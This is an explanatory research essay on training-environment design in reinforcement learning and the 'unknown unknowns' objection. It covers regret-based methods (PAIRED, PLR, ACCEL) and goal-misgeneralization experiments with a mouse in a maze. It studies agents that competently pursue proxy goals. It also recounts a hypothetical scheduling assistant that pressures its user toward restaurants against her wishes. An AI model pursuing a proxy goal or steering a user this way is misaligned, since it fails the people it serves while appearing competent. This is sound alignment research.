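# Fixed Environment Parameterizations and the Unknown-Unknowns Objection to Scaling Environment Design

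## How training environments are parameterized and chosen

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Environment design is the choice of which environments the program practises in. Researchers usually write a template with adjustable parameters, such as the layout of a maze or the friction of a floor, and have a computer generate many environments from it instead of building them one at a time. They hope that a program with enough varied practice will learn what its designers wanted rather than a habit that happened to earn the same reward.

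The objection to this hope is that anything the designer did not make into a blank in the template stays the same, however the computer fills in the rest. Some of these constants may matter once the program leaves training. If the designer never thought of one of them, it is an "unknown unknown", and more practice on the same template will not reveal it. How serious this problem is depends on how the templates work and on what researchers mean by scaling them up.

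### A mouse in a maze

For example, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a simulated world for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. It is a grid of 13 by 13 squares. Some squares hold walls, one holds a mouse and another holds a piece of cheese. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right, and the move fails if a wall or the edge of the grid is in the way. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 128 steps with no reward.

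The program that steers the mouse is the agent. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese as input and outputs those probabilities. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. Discounting makes short routes worth more than long ones. If the shortest path to the cheese has d steps, the best possible return is γ^(d−1). With an illustrative γ of 0.99 and cheese ten steps away, a mouse on the shortest path gets about 0.91, one that takes 30 steps gets about 0.75, and one that never arrives gets 0.

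A level is one complete maze, with every wall, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's square specified. If the mouse and the cheese must be on different open squares and each of the other 167 squares may or may not hold a wall, the grid allows about 5 × 10^54 levels. An agent will see only a tiny fraction of these, so someone or something has to choose which ones.

### Underspecified environments

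The usual mathematical model of such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process. It lists the available actions A, the observations O that the agent can receive, the states S of the world, a transition function T that gives the chances of each next state, a function I that determines what the agent observes in each state, a reward function R and the discount factor γ. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, added one item to the list, a set Θ of free parameters:

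M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, with T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S).

Δ(S) stands for the probability distributions over states. The second expression says that what happens next depends on the state, the action and also the parameters: a step to the left succeeds in one maze and fails in another because the walls differ. As long as nobody has set the parameters, the environment is "underspecified". Setting them to a particular value θ turns it into an ordinary decision process M_θ, which is a level. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, compare the underspecified version to a level editor, and the comparison is a good one. (Dennis and colleagues also let the parameters change from one time step to the next, as when varying forces push on a simulated robot. The maze needs only one setting per episode.)

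The parameterization Θ specifies what can vary and the values each thing may take, and therefore the set of all levels that training could use. In the mouse's world, only the wall layout, the starting square and the cheese's square can vary. The size of the grid, the number of pieces of cheese and the rule that cheese is worth +1 are fixed features, the same in all 5 × 10^54 levels.

The developer writes this list. Dennis and colleagues wanted to automate a different task, deciding how often each kind of situation should come up. In their example, a robot picks objects out of a warehouse bin. The developer may not know which arrangements of objects are typical, but can easily say that the objects' positions vary. An algorithm can then work out which positions are worth practising on.

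Besides saving labour, they hoped automatic generation might turn up, before deployment, situations the designer had not considered. Many risks, they note, come from systems acting unexpectedly in such situations. In one sense their experiments support this hope. Their algorithm placed blocks one by one on a grid and produced walled, maze-like passages, although nobody had given it the idea of a maze. But this was an unforeseen combination of foreseen parameters, so it does not show that the method can produce surprises that need a parameter nobody listed.

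### From random levels to high-regret levels

The simplest way to choose levels is domain randomization, which draws them from a fixed distribution over Θ. Dennis and colleagues treat it as uniform sampling, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a generator that puts a wall on each square with probability 25% and then places the mouse and the cheese. Either choice fixes a training distribution, meaning how often each level comes up, and the agent learns to do well on average over it. A training distribution can give little or no weight to some levels in Θ. Dennis and colleagues object that scattered random walls seldom form anything as structured as a long corridor, and that the difficulty never adapts to what the agent has already learned.

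Another option is to let an adversary pick the levels on which the agent earns least, but this fails in the maze because the adversary can wall in the cheese. The mouse then learns nothing, because it earns no reward whatever it does.

Regret avoids the problem. It is the best return that any policy could achieve in a level, minus the return that the current policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

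where V is the expected return and π the current policy. With the cheese walled in, the best achievable return is 0, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing. With the cheese ten steps away and γ = 0.99, the mouse that takes 30 steps has a regret of about 0.17, and the mouse that never arrives has a regret of 0.91. High regret picks out levels that the agent could solve and does not.

Unsupervised environment design (UED), the name that Dennis and colleagues gave to the general problem, usually runs as a loop built on this quantity. An adversary picks levels, the agent trains on them, the algorithm estimates the regret again for the changed agent, and the adversary picks anew. The ideal behind the loop is minimax expected regret:

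min over π of max over Λ in Δ(Θ) of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a distribution over levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret under it. In words, find the policy whose regret is smallest when the levels are the worst possible ones for it. The rule comes from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for choices made without known probabilities. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the learning process reaches an equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the side choosing the levels can do better by changing its play, the agent's policy satisfies the rule. Real training runs need not get there. And the maximum ranges over Δ(Θ), so "worst possible" means worst among the levels that the parameterization contains.

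The best achievable return is unknown in most levels, so the main algorithms estimate regret. They differ in how they estimate it and in where their levels come from.

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), from the same 2020 paper, trains three networks. The adversary builds a level one object at a time, placing the agent's starting square, then the goal, then an obstacle at every further step. Two agents then play the level several times: the protagonist, which the designers want to train, and the antagonist, which is there for comparison. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this estimate, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. On two difficult hand-drawn mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization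 never succeeded. The adversary is the method's weak point. Mediratta and colleagues point out that in the maze it must set more than 169 parameters before it gets any feedback, while both agents keep changing, and that its designs often collapse into a narrow set. They made PAIRED perform as well as rival methods by rewarding variety and letting the protagonist imitate the antagonist.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) uses a random generator instead of a learned designer. In the version described in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), the generator proposes levels, and a buffer of fixed size keeps those with the highest estimated regret. In each round, a weighted coin toss decides whether the agent plays a fresh level or trains on a stored one. The agent doesn't learn from a fresh level, but the algorithm scores the level and stores it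 if the score is high enough. A stored level gets a new score when the agent trains on it. One way to estimate regret is to compare the highest return the agent has ever had in a level with the return it currently expects there. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the rule for choosing stored levels, which is a weighted mix of a preference for levels that rank high on regret and a preference for levels whose scores are old. Jiang and colleagues showed that the minimax guarantee at equilibrium depends on not training on fresh levels.

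PLR can keep only levels that its generator produces. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds a step to the same loop. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal, and keeps the altered level if its regret is high. This relies on regret varying smoothly with the parameters, so that levels similar to a hard one tend to be hard as well. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods did. A person also writes the list of permitted edits. In their main experiments with the mouse, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to the walls and the starting square but not to the cheese's position.

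The outline has changed little since. In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) still pair a random generator with a buffer, but they consider the regret score biased or noisy. They instead score a level by how far a trial training step on it would move the policy's parameters. On unfamiliar mazes, their agents averaged 0.964 over the middle half of results, compared with 0.808 for the strongest earlier method.

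### Corner or cheese

Suppose now that the cheese is in the top left corner in every training level. A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner take the same paths and earn the same return. The designers reward reaching the cheese, so that is the true goal. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns about as much return in training. The proxy works because of a spurious correlation, a link between a feature (the corner) and success that holds in training but can fail afterwards.

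A mouse that has learned to head for a particular corner of a maze, rather than for the cheese that was there in training, fails when the cheese is moved. It still navigates the maze skillfully, but it goes to the empty corner and stays there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as an agent getting low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to pursue a different reward. The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent bumps into walls or freezes. The mouse's reward function was correct throughout, so checking it for errors would not have revealed the problem.

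Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the true goal during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns. That depends on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm, and the researchers expect agents to be more likely to learn proxies with simpler features or more frequent rewards.

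A level with reachable cheese away from the corner is normally a distinguishing level, meaning one that separates the two goals, because a policy that is perfect on the proxy goal can score 0 on the other.

### What scaling can mean

"Scaling environment design" can refer to three different things, and the mouse shows why it matters which one a speaker has in mind.

More diversity can mean more levels from the same generator. Suppose the cheese's square is a free parameter, but the generator puts the cheese in the corner 9,999 times out of 10,000. Generating ten times as many levels will produce about ten times as many that distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner, but their share stays the same. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most one ten-thousandth of the average return, and ordinary training may never correct so small a loss. Langosco and colleagues used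 procedurally generated game levels that were already very diverse, and concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

Scaling can also mean selecting better among the levels that Θ contains, and regret helps with this. When the generator produces a rare maze with the cheese off the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has high regret, so PLR stores the level and replays it far more often than random sampling would. PAIRED, PLR, ACCEL and PACE all improve this selection, and each takes Θ as given.

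It can also mean a larger Θ. If the code fixes the cheese in the corner, neither an adversary nor a buffer can move it until someone makes the cheese's position a parameter.

Selecting levels from Θ and enlarging Θ are harder to separate in running code than on paper. The formal description may include the cheese's position as a parameter, while the generator always puts the cheese in the corner and the editor never moves it. PLR and ACCEL would then find no distinguishing levels, even though Θ contains many. In practice, these methods are limited to the levels that the generator and the edits can reach. Parker-Holder and colleagues also expect random search to get worse as the design space Θ grows, because a random draw is less likely to produce a level that the agent can still learn from.

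## Why no choice of levels can break a correlation that all of them share

If the cheese always sits in the corner, a designer who notices can move it. The unknown-unknowns objection concerns correlations that nobody notices and that hold in every level of Θ. Its premises are:

1. Every training level comes from Θ, whatever method chooses the levels.
2. The rewards favour one policy over another only if the two earn different returns in those levels.
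3. Some feature accompanies success in every level of Θ, so closely that a policy that pursues the feature perfectly also earns the best possible return in each one.
4. In deployment, the feature and success sometimes come apart.
5. The designer did not think of the feature, so nobody made it a parameter.

Therefore, no choice of levels from Θ can reward the agent for pursuing the true goal instead of the feature, and the agent may fail in deployment after performing flawlessly in training.

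Premises 1 and 2 are close to true by definition. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims about a particular generator and deployment, so they may hold for one simulator and fail for another. Premise 5 explains why the problem persists, since a designer who knew about the feature would often vary it. It also makes the objection awkward to test, because giving an example of an unknown unknown makes it known. Experiments therefore have to use features that the researchers know about and deliberately hold fixed.

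### Seen, unsampled and out of reach

A level that the agent meets after training may be one it trained on. It may also belong to Θ but never have been sampled in training, as is true of almost every maze in the mouse's world. Or it may lie outside Θ, like a maze with white cheese when the code makes all cheese yellow.

In levels the agent trains on, the rewards can correct a wrong goal directly. For unsampled levels in Θ, the designer can hope that the agent generalizes and can also search for levels with high regret, as PLR and ACCEL do. Outside Θ, the designer can only hope that the agent generalizes, because no search over Θ will find a level with white cheese. People use "unseen" both for unsampled levels in Θ and for situations outside it, so a high score on unseen levels may be no evidence about features that the generator holds fixed.

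### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the argument precise by classifying levels. They write R for the true goal and R̃ for the proxy goal, both of which are reward functions. V_R(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ when R supplies the rewards, and V_R̃(π; θ) is the same quantity when R̃ does. A level θ is non-distinguishing if

arg max over π of V_R̃(π; θ) ⊆ arg max over π of V_R(π; θ).

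"Arg max" is the set of policies with the highest return, and ⊆ means that the first set lies inside the second. So in a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalizes a policy for pursuing the proxy perfectly.

A level is C-distinguishing, for C ≥ 0, if some policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible return under R. When C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. When C is larger, some levels are neither, because policies that are optimal for R̃ can fall short of the best return under R there, but never by more than C.

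A level's classification depends on how policies that are optimal for the corner goal do by the cheese goal, not on whether a mouse that seeks cheese would also do well by the corner goal. The word "some" in the definition means that one corner-optimal policy doing badly by the cheese goal is enough to make a level distinguishing. If walls seal off the corner, for example, every policy earns 0 by the corner goal, so every policy counts as optimal for it, including one that fetches the cheese from elsewhere and one that never moves. The level is distinguishing because the mouse that never moves doesn't get the cheese, although plenty of other corner-optimal policies do well.

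### Two theorems about rare levels

Λ_train and Λ_deploy are distributions over Θ that give the frequency of each level in training and in deployment. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Real training stops short of the optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it returns some policy whose objective value is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

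Theorem 1 concerns the objective behind domain randomization, which is the highest average return over Λ_train. It assumes that returns run from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

V_R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max over π′ of V_R(π′; Λ_train) − ε

and

V_R(π; Λ_deploy) < max over π′ of V_R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC.

The proof constructs a policy that training can accept but that loses more than βC in deployment. In every distinguishing level, the policy follows the proxy in a way that loses more than C, and in all other levels it follows the proxy in any optimal way. In training it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of levels.

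Theorem 2 concerns minimax expected regret. Write G_R for regret measured by the true goal. If the largest value of G_R(π; Λ), over all Λ in Δ(Θ), is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve, then

V_R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max over π′ of V_R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε.

The result does not depend on the share α, so distinguishing levels can be as rare as one likes in Λ_train. In this model the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can behave optimally in all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of 0 therefore has a regret of at most ε under every distribution over Θ, including Λ_deploy. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every distribution over Θ must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

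Two of the theorem's idealizations matter in practice. The theorem assumes that the adversary searches perfectly, and the bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. The bound also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. When two levels look alike but require opposite moves, every policy incurs some regret on at least one of them, and minimax training then gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels below that amount.

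### The edge of the level space

The proof of Theorem 2 depends on Λ_deploy being a distribution over Θ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this limit explicitly, claiming robustness to any shift "within the specified level space". They assume that training can use distinguishing levels once someone or something has identified them, and that the rewards in those levels are reliable. To support the first assumption, they point to the wide range of situations that simulators, generative environment models and learned world models can produce. The designer does not have to know the proxy goal or be able to say which levels are distinguishing. They add that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and refer to work on agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

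They don't take that case further, but a corollary follows from their definitions. Suppose every level in Θ is non-distinguishing for R and R̃, and let π̃ be a policy that is optimal for R̃ in every level.

- By the definition of a non-distinguishing level, π̃ is also optimal for R in every level, so G_R(π̃; θ) = 0 for every θ in Θ.
- The regret under a distribution is the average of the regrets in its levels, so G_R(π̃; Λ) = 0 for every Λ in Δ(Θ).
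- The worst-case regret of π̃ is therefore 0. Regret is never negative, so no policy can do better.

A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly is thus an exact solution of the minimax regret problem, so minimax regret cannot exclude it. Even an adversary with unlimited computing power and perfect regret estimates could not find a level where this policy has regret. Theorem 2 remains true, but it does not protect against this policy, because no distribution over this Θ contains levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal.

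This limits what one can expect from scaling, even if it is arguably trivial, since no learning method comes with guarantees about situations it cannot sample. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that minimax regret should suit increasingly capable systems, because such systems will also make more capable adversaries, better at finding or building rare situations with high regret. By the corollary, that improvement does not help with a feature that Θ holds fixed.

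### Yellow cheese

In another version of the maze, the mouse sees a colour picture instead of a list of positions. The generator still varies the same three things, but it always draws the cheese, and only the cheese, in yellow. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores discounting and assumes that the mouse can always reach the cheese in time, so an episode returns 1 if the mouse reaches it and 0 otherwise.

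The policies "reach the cheese" and "reach the yellow thing" make identical moves in every level of Θ, so both reach the same square and earn a return of 1. Both have zero regret on every level, which makes them equally good solutions under domain randomization, PLR, ACCEL or an ideal adversary. They differ only in how the network would act on observations that the generator cannot produce.

Suppose that half of the deployment levels contain white cheese and a yellow decoy that is worth nothing. The first policy still averages 1. The second goes to the decoy in those levels and waits there until time runs out, so it averages 0.5, half of the available return. No amount of training on the original Θ would have produced a level in which the second policy lost any return.

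Suppose next that someone does think of colour and adds a generator setting that puts white cheese and a yellow decoy in 0.5% of levels. The larger level space now contains distinguishing levels.

| Levels | Average return, "reach the cheese" | Average return, "reach the yellow thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Original training levels, all with yellow cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Training levels after the change, 0.5% with white cheese | 1 | 0.995 |
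| Deployment levels, 50% with white cheese | 1 | 0.5 |

If training only gets within 1% of the best average return, then ε is 0.01 and α is 0.005, so Theorem 1 applies. The policy that seeks yellow things is 0.005 below the optimum, within the tolerance, but still loses 0.5 in deployment.

Raising the share to 2% would rule out this policy, because its training loss would rise to 0.02. It would not rule out a policy that pursues the decoy in half of the white-cheese levels. That policy's loss would be 0.01 in training, just within the tolerance, and 0.25 in deployment. Nobody knows ε in advance for a real training run, though in experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, domain randomization needed roughly 1% to 10% of levels to be distinguishing, depending on the environment, to learn the true goal.

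Minimax regret does much better, but only once someone has thought to make the cheese's colour a setting. The adversary can then make every level a white-cheese level, where the policy that seeks yellow things has a regret of 1, far above the tolerance of 0.01.

### Features that stay fixed

Colour is an easy feature to think of. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) recommend more diverse training data as a remedy for wrong goals, but they call anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before deployment "a core difficulty". They are especially doubtful about covering what they call "fixed" features, which did not change during training.

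Shah and colleagues' main illustration is a hypothetical assistant that learns to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant may learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where she prefers them. When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, it tries to talk her into going out. The fixed feature was the absence of a pandemic. They list others, such as the absence of a major world war, cheap and plentiful clean water in developed countries, and the fact that quantum computing has not replaced classical computing. A developer could have simulated a change in any of these features, but would have had little reason to for a scheduling assistant.

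The story is invented, but they also cite real failures in image classification, which they consider a relatively simple setting. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. Another was more likely to predict pneumonia for X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. These cases make premise 5 plausible, because competent people overlooked a correlation in data in front of them. The cases are an imperfect guide to generated levels, though, because a collection of photographs includes variation nobody planned, whereas a generator like the one in the mouse story varies only what its designer listed. But once somebody notices a correlation, the designer of a generator can break it with a line of code.

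Shah and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the fixed feature was the number of unknown variables. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task in which it had to ask for the values of the unknowns and then evaluate an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so doing the task well had always involved asking at least one question. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although the instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values.

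Driving illustrates how long a complete list of features would have to be. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that a stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and that a driver should disregard one that is printed on a shirt, on the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer. They regard machine learning systems as brittle to such "unknown unknowns", and argue that systems will also have to adapt after deployment because nobody can anticipate everything during training.

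The same limit applies to methods that look for spurious correlations directly. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, review a family of them called invariant learning. These methods train a predictor on data from several environments and try to keep only those features whose relation to the right answer is the same in all of them. In symbols, they look for features Φ(X) of the input X such that

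P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₁) = P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₂)

for every pair of environments e₁ and e₂ in the collection, where Y is the right answer and E is the environment. A feature that predicts well in one environment and badly in another fails this test. But yellow marks the cheese perfectly in every environment that the mouse's generator can supply, so colour passes the test as easily as shape does.

Adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, has a similar problem. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that some of those inputs are difficult to produce during training, such as future situations that nobody can predict in complete detail. The post builds on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to let the adversary describe such a situation instead of constructing it. This would help with situations that people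 can describe but not simulate. It is less clear that it would help with a feature that is also missing from the descriptions.

### A possible goal and a learned goal

Theorem 1 establishes only that a bad policy exists among those that training might return, and the corollary establishes only that minimax regret does not remove it. Neither result implies that the mouse will chase yellow things. Which policy training returns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of their model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own account leaves it out too, and add that it will typically make either the intended goal or the wrong one much more likely than the other.

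Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment like the yellow-cheese example. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a general preference for colour over shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined the same task and found that the software shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents in it by the same procedure, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the particular training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference.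 When the line was green, many agents preferred it and others preferred the gem.

Their explanation is that an image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and which one it uses is arbitrary. Agents that rely on the green channel then follow a green line, which a human observer may mistake for an interest in shape. The explanation is probably incomplete, because in a regression across agents, the preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line.

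These results weaken the objection by making it harder to predict confidently that a fixed feature will produce a particular wrong goal, since agents with the same training and competence ended up with different preferences. But they also support it, because they suggest that thinking of the right feature may not be enough. A designer who worried about colour might draw half of the training lines in yellow and half in red. The lines would look different to people, but both colours show up in the red channel. If the network used that channel, the feature it relied on would still be fixed, and an agent that followed it would succeed in every training level.

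Nobody seems to know how often fixed features lead to wrong goals. Shah and colleagues chose many of their examples because they show this failure, and they say such examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. They call for estimates of the fraction of fixed features that lead to wrong goals when varied at test time. Without those estimates, a long list of fixed features is weak evidence of a large risk, because most of them may be harmless.

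### The weak form and the strong form

The objection can mean two things. The weak version is that the guarantee covers only levels in Θ, so no way of choosing training levels can ensure that the agent pursues the true goal where a fixed feature changes. The strong version is that training inside Θ does nothing to help outside it, so more levels, better selection and new parameters of the wrong kind are all equally useless against a fixed feature.

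The weak form follows from the corollary whenever premise 3 is true, without any assumptions about how neural networks learn. The strong form needs such an assumption, because many policies can have zero regret throughout Θ and training returns only one of them. Variation inside Θ may affect which one it returns, even if it cannot shrink the set of zero-regret policies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a hint of this when they replaced the textured backgrounds of their mazes with plain black. The pattern of preferences between lines and gems changed, although the background has nothing to do with the goal. They changed the background in the tests as well as in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. More direct evidence against the strong form includes the finding by Shah and colleagues that agents trained with a coin somewhere in the last fifth of a game level learned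 to collect it anywhere.

This kind of influence may not favour the true goal. More varied backgrounds could make the shape of the cheese easier to learn, or make its colour stand out more reliably as everything else changes. Which effect occurs probably depends on the feature and the network, and neither theorem applies to this question.

Someone who needs assurance before deploying a system whose first serious failure would be intolerable has a problem even if only the weak form is true. But someone who wants a warehouse robot to drop fewer objects can accept the weak form and continue the work, provided the strong form is false for most of the features the robot will encounter.

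## Experiments at the edge of the parameterization

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens when a known feature stays constant in all or nearly all training levels. They built three small grid worlds and varied the share α of distinguishing levels in training from none to all.

### Three worlds

The researchers wrote two level generators for each world. One makes levels in which the true goal and the proxy goal lead to much the same behaviour, and the other mostly makes levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Each training level comes from the second generator with probability α and otherwise from the first. The researchers tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They tested the agents mainly on levels from the second generator, but also on levels from the first.

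The first world is the maze in which the cheese usually sits in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish has lost its chance at the cheese. In the third, the mouse picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only chests earn a reward. The usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth fetching. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes time there. (The line between the two kinds of level is blurry in this world, because the best order for collecting things depends on the layout.)

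The network receives the position of each type of object as a separate grid of zeros and ones. The cheese and the dish are interchangeable in this format, so the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's grid and one of the cheese's, which nudges agents towards the dish.

The researchers trained agents with domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL. PLR and ACCEL need an estimate of regret, and they supplied two. The sampled estimate compares the agent's best return so far in a level with its current average there. The "oracle" estimate replaces the best return so far with the true maximum, which a path-finding program calculates for each maze. The oracle represents better estimators than researchers have in practice.

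Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in the world with keys, counting only the steps that updated the policy. PLR and ACCEL used further steps to score levels, and their runs took roughly twice as long. In the corner maze, the researchers repeated each run with eight random seeds.

### How few distinguishing levels are enough

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the corner or the surplus keys unless about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough. Below these shares, agents still did well in the usual levels, and in the distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy goal.

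These percentages depend on the setup. When the researchers gave the dish a single grid, like the cheese, domain randomization worked fairly well even with very small shares, but extra copies of the dish's grid made it much more likely to fail. The share that training needs therefore seems to depend on how prominent the proxy is in what the agent sees, so a designer who hasn't identified the proxy can't work out that share.

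In the dish world, the researchers continued domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps, with three seeds. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, the extra training helped less and less, and 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization still did worse than 200 million steps of most UED methods.

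Selecting levels by regret helped more. In the corner maze, agents trained with PLR or ACCEL learned to fetch the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomization needed 10%. This held for both regret estimates. In these runs, the mouse trained on distinguishing levels more often than it would have with the generator alone.

ACCEL with the oracle was the strongest combination. It learned the true goal in all three worlds at every positive α tested, including 0.00001. Each round of training uses 256 parallel copies of the environment for 128 steps, so 200 million steps make about 6,100 rounds. ACCEL draws about one fresh batch of levels per round, so if each copy gets one fresh level, the generator supplies roughly 1.6 million levels. At α = 0.00001, only about 16 of those come from the distinguishing generator. ACCEL could make more levels like these by editing them,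 because its edits left the cheese where it was.

Other combinations failed at higher shares, and PLR with the sampled estimate was the least robust. In the world with keys, the sampled estimate was so misleading that ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

An agent that does well on average can still fail on some levels. The researchers tested one agent from each condition of the corner maze on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. With better methods and higher shares, agents generally fetched the cheese from more squares, but some had blind spots where they did not reliably fetch it.

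Training with an adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return worked badly, as one would expect when it can pick levels where the cheese is unreachable. In the corner maze, such levels made up around 80% of the adversary's buffer for most values of α, compared with around 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The resulting agents were not competent even in the usual levels.

Training only on distinguishing levels does not solve everything either, because it replaces one constant in the training levels with another. In the keys-and-chests environment, agents trained at α = 1 had never had to manage with few keys and many chests, so they did worse in the usual levels.

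### No distinguishing levels at all

Setting α to 0 reproduces the situation the objection describes. Domain randomization, PLR and the main version of ACCEL then cannot correct a corner-seeking mouse. The oracle doesn't help either, because it measures regret correctly, and the mouse's regret is 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed what ACCEL's edits could do. Each variant makes 12 small edits in sequence to a stored level. The variants differ as follows in the corner maze.

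| Variant of ACCEL | Edits | Cheese's position when α is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (the main version) | All 12 change a wall or the mouse's starting square | Always the corner |
| Constant | 11 like those above, then one that puts the cheese on a random square with probability α and in the corner otherwise | Always the corner |
| Binomial | Each of the 12 has a 1 in 12 chance of being an α-weighted move of the cheese | Always the corner |
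| Unrestricted | 11 like those in the first row, then one that puts the cheese on a random square | Any open square |

At positive values of α, the identity variant did better than the constant variant, with the binomial variant in between. This is probably because when the identity variant edits a rare level with the cheese outside the corner, the cheese stays outside the corner, whereas the constant variant almost always puts it back in the corner.

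The unrestricted variant filled its buffer with distinguishing levels at every value of α and with both regret estimates. Its agents learned the true goal even at α = 0.

The agent learned the right goal even though the generator never produced a distinguishing level, but this result doesn't contradict the objection, which concerns features that have no parameter. The researchers' description of a level lists the cheese's square as a parameter, and they also wrote the edit that changes it. At α = 0 the generator uses one value of this parameter, while Θ contains 168 others. The edit made those values available to training without adding anything to Θ.

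In the world with keys, the edit depended even more on what the researchers knew. The parameterization allows up to ten keys and ten chests, but the "unrestricted" edit only chooses, with equal probability, between 3 keys with 10 chests and 10 keys with 3 chests, the two kinds of level the researchers had built the test around. None of the variants could have produced white cheese in any world without someone first rewriting the environment, because the agent's input includes the cheese's position but not its colour.

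The unrestricted edits do solve a narrower problem. If edits can reset every listed parameter over its full range, the designer does not need to know which parameter hides a proxy. This guards against a generator that undersamples part of Θ, which may be a common mistake, but not against a feature missing from the list.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is part of Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels that researchers use to study generalization. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and wins by touching a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. This fixed feature came with the game, whereas in the grid worlds the researchers chose which feature to withhold.

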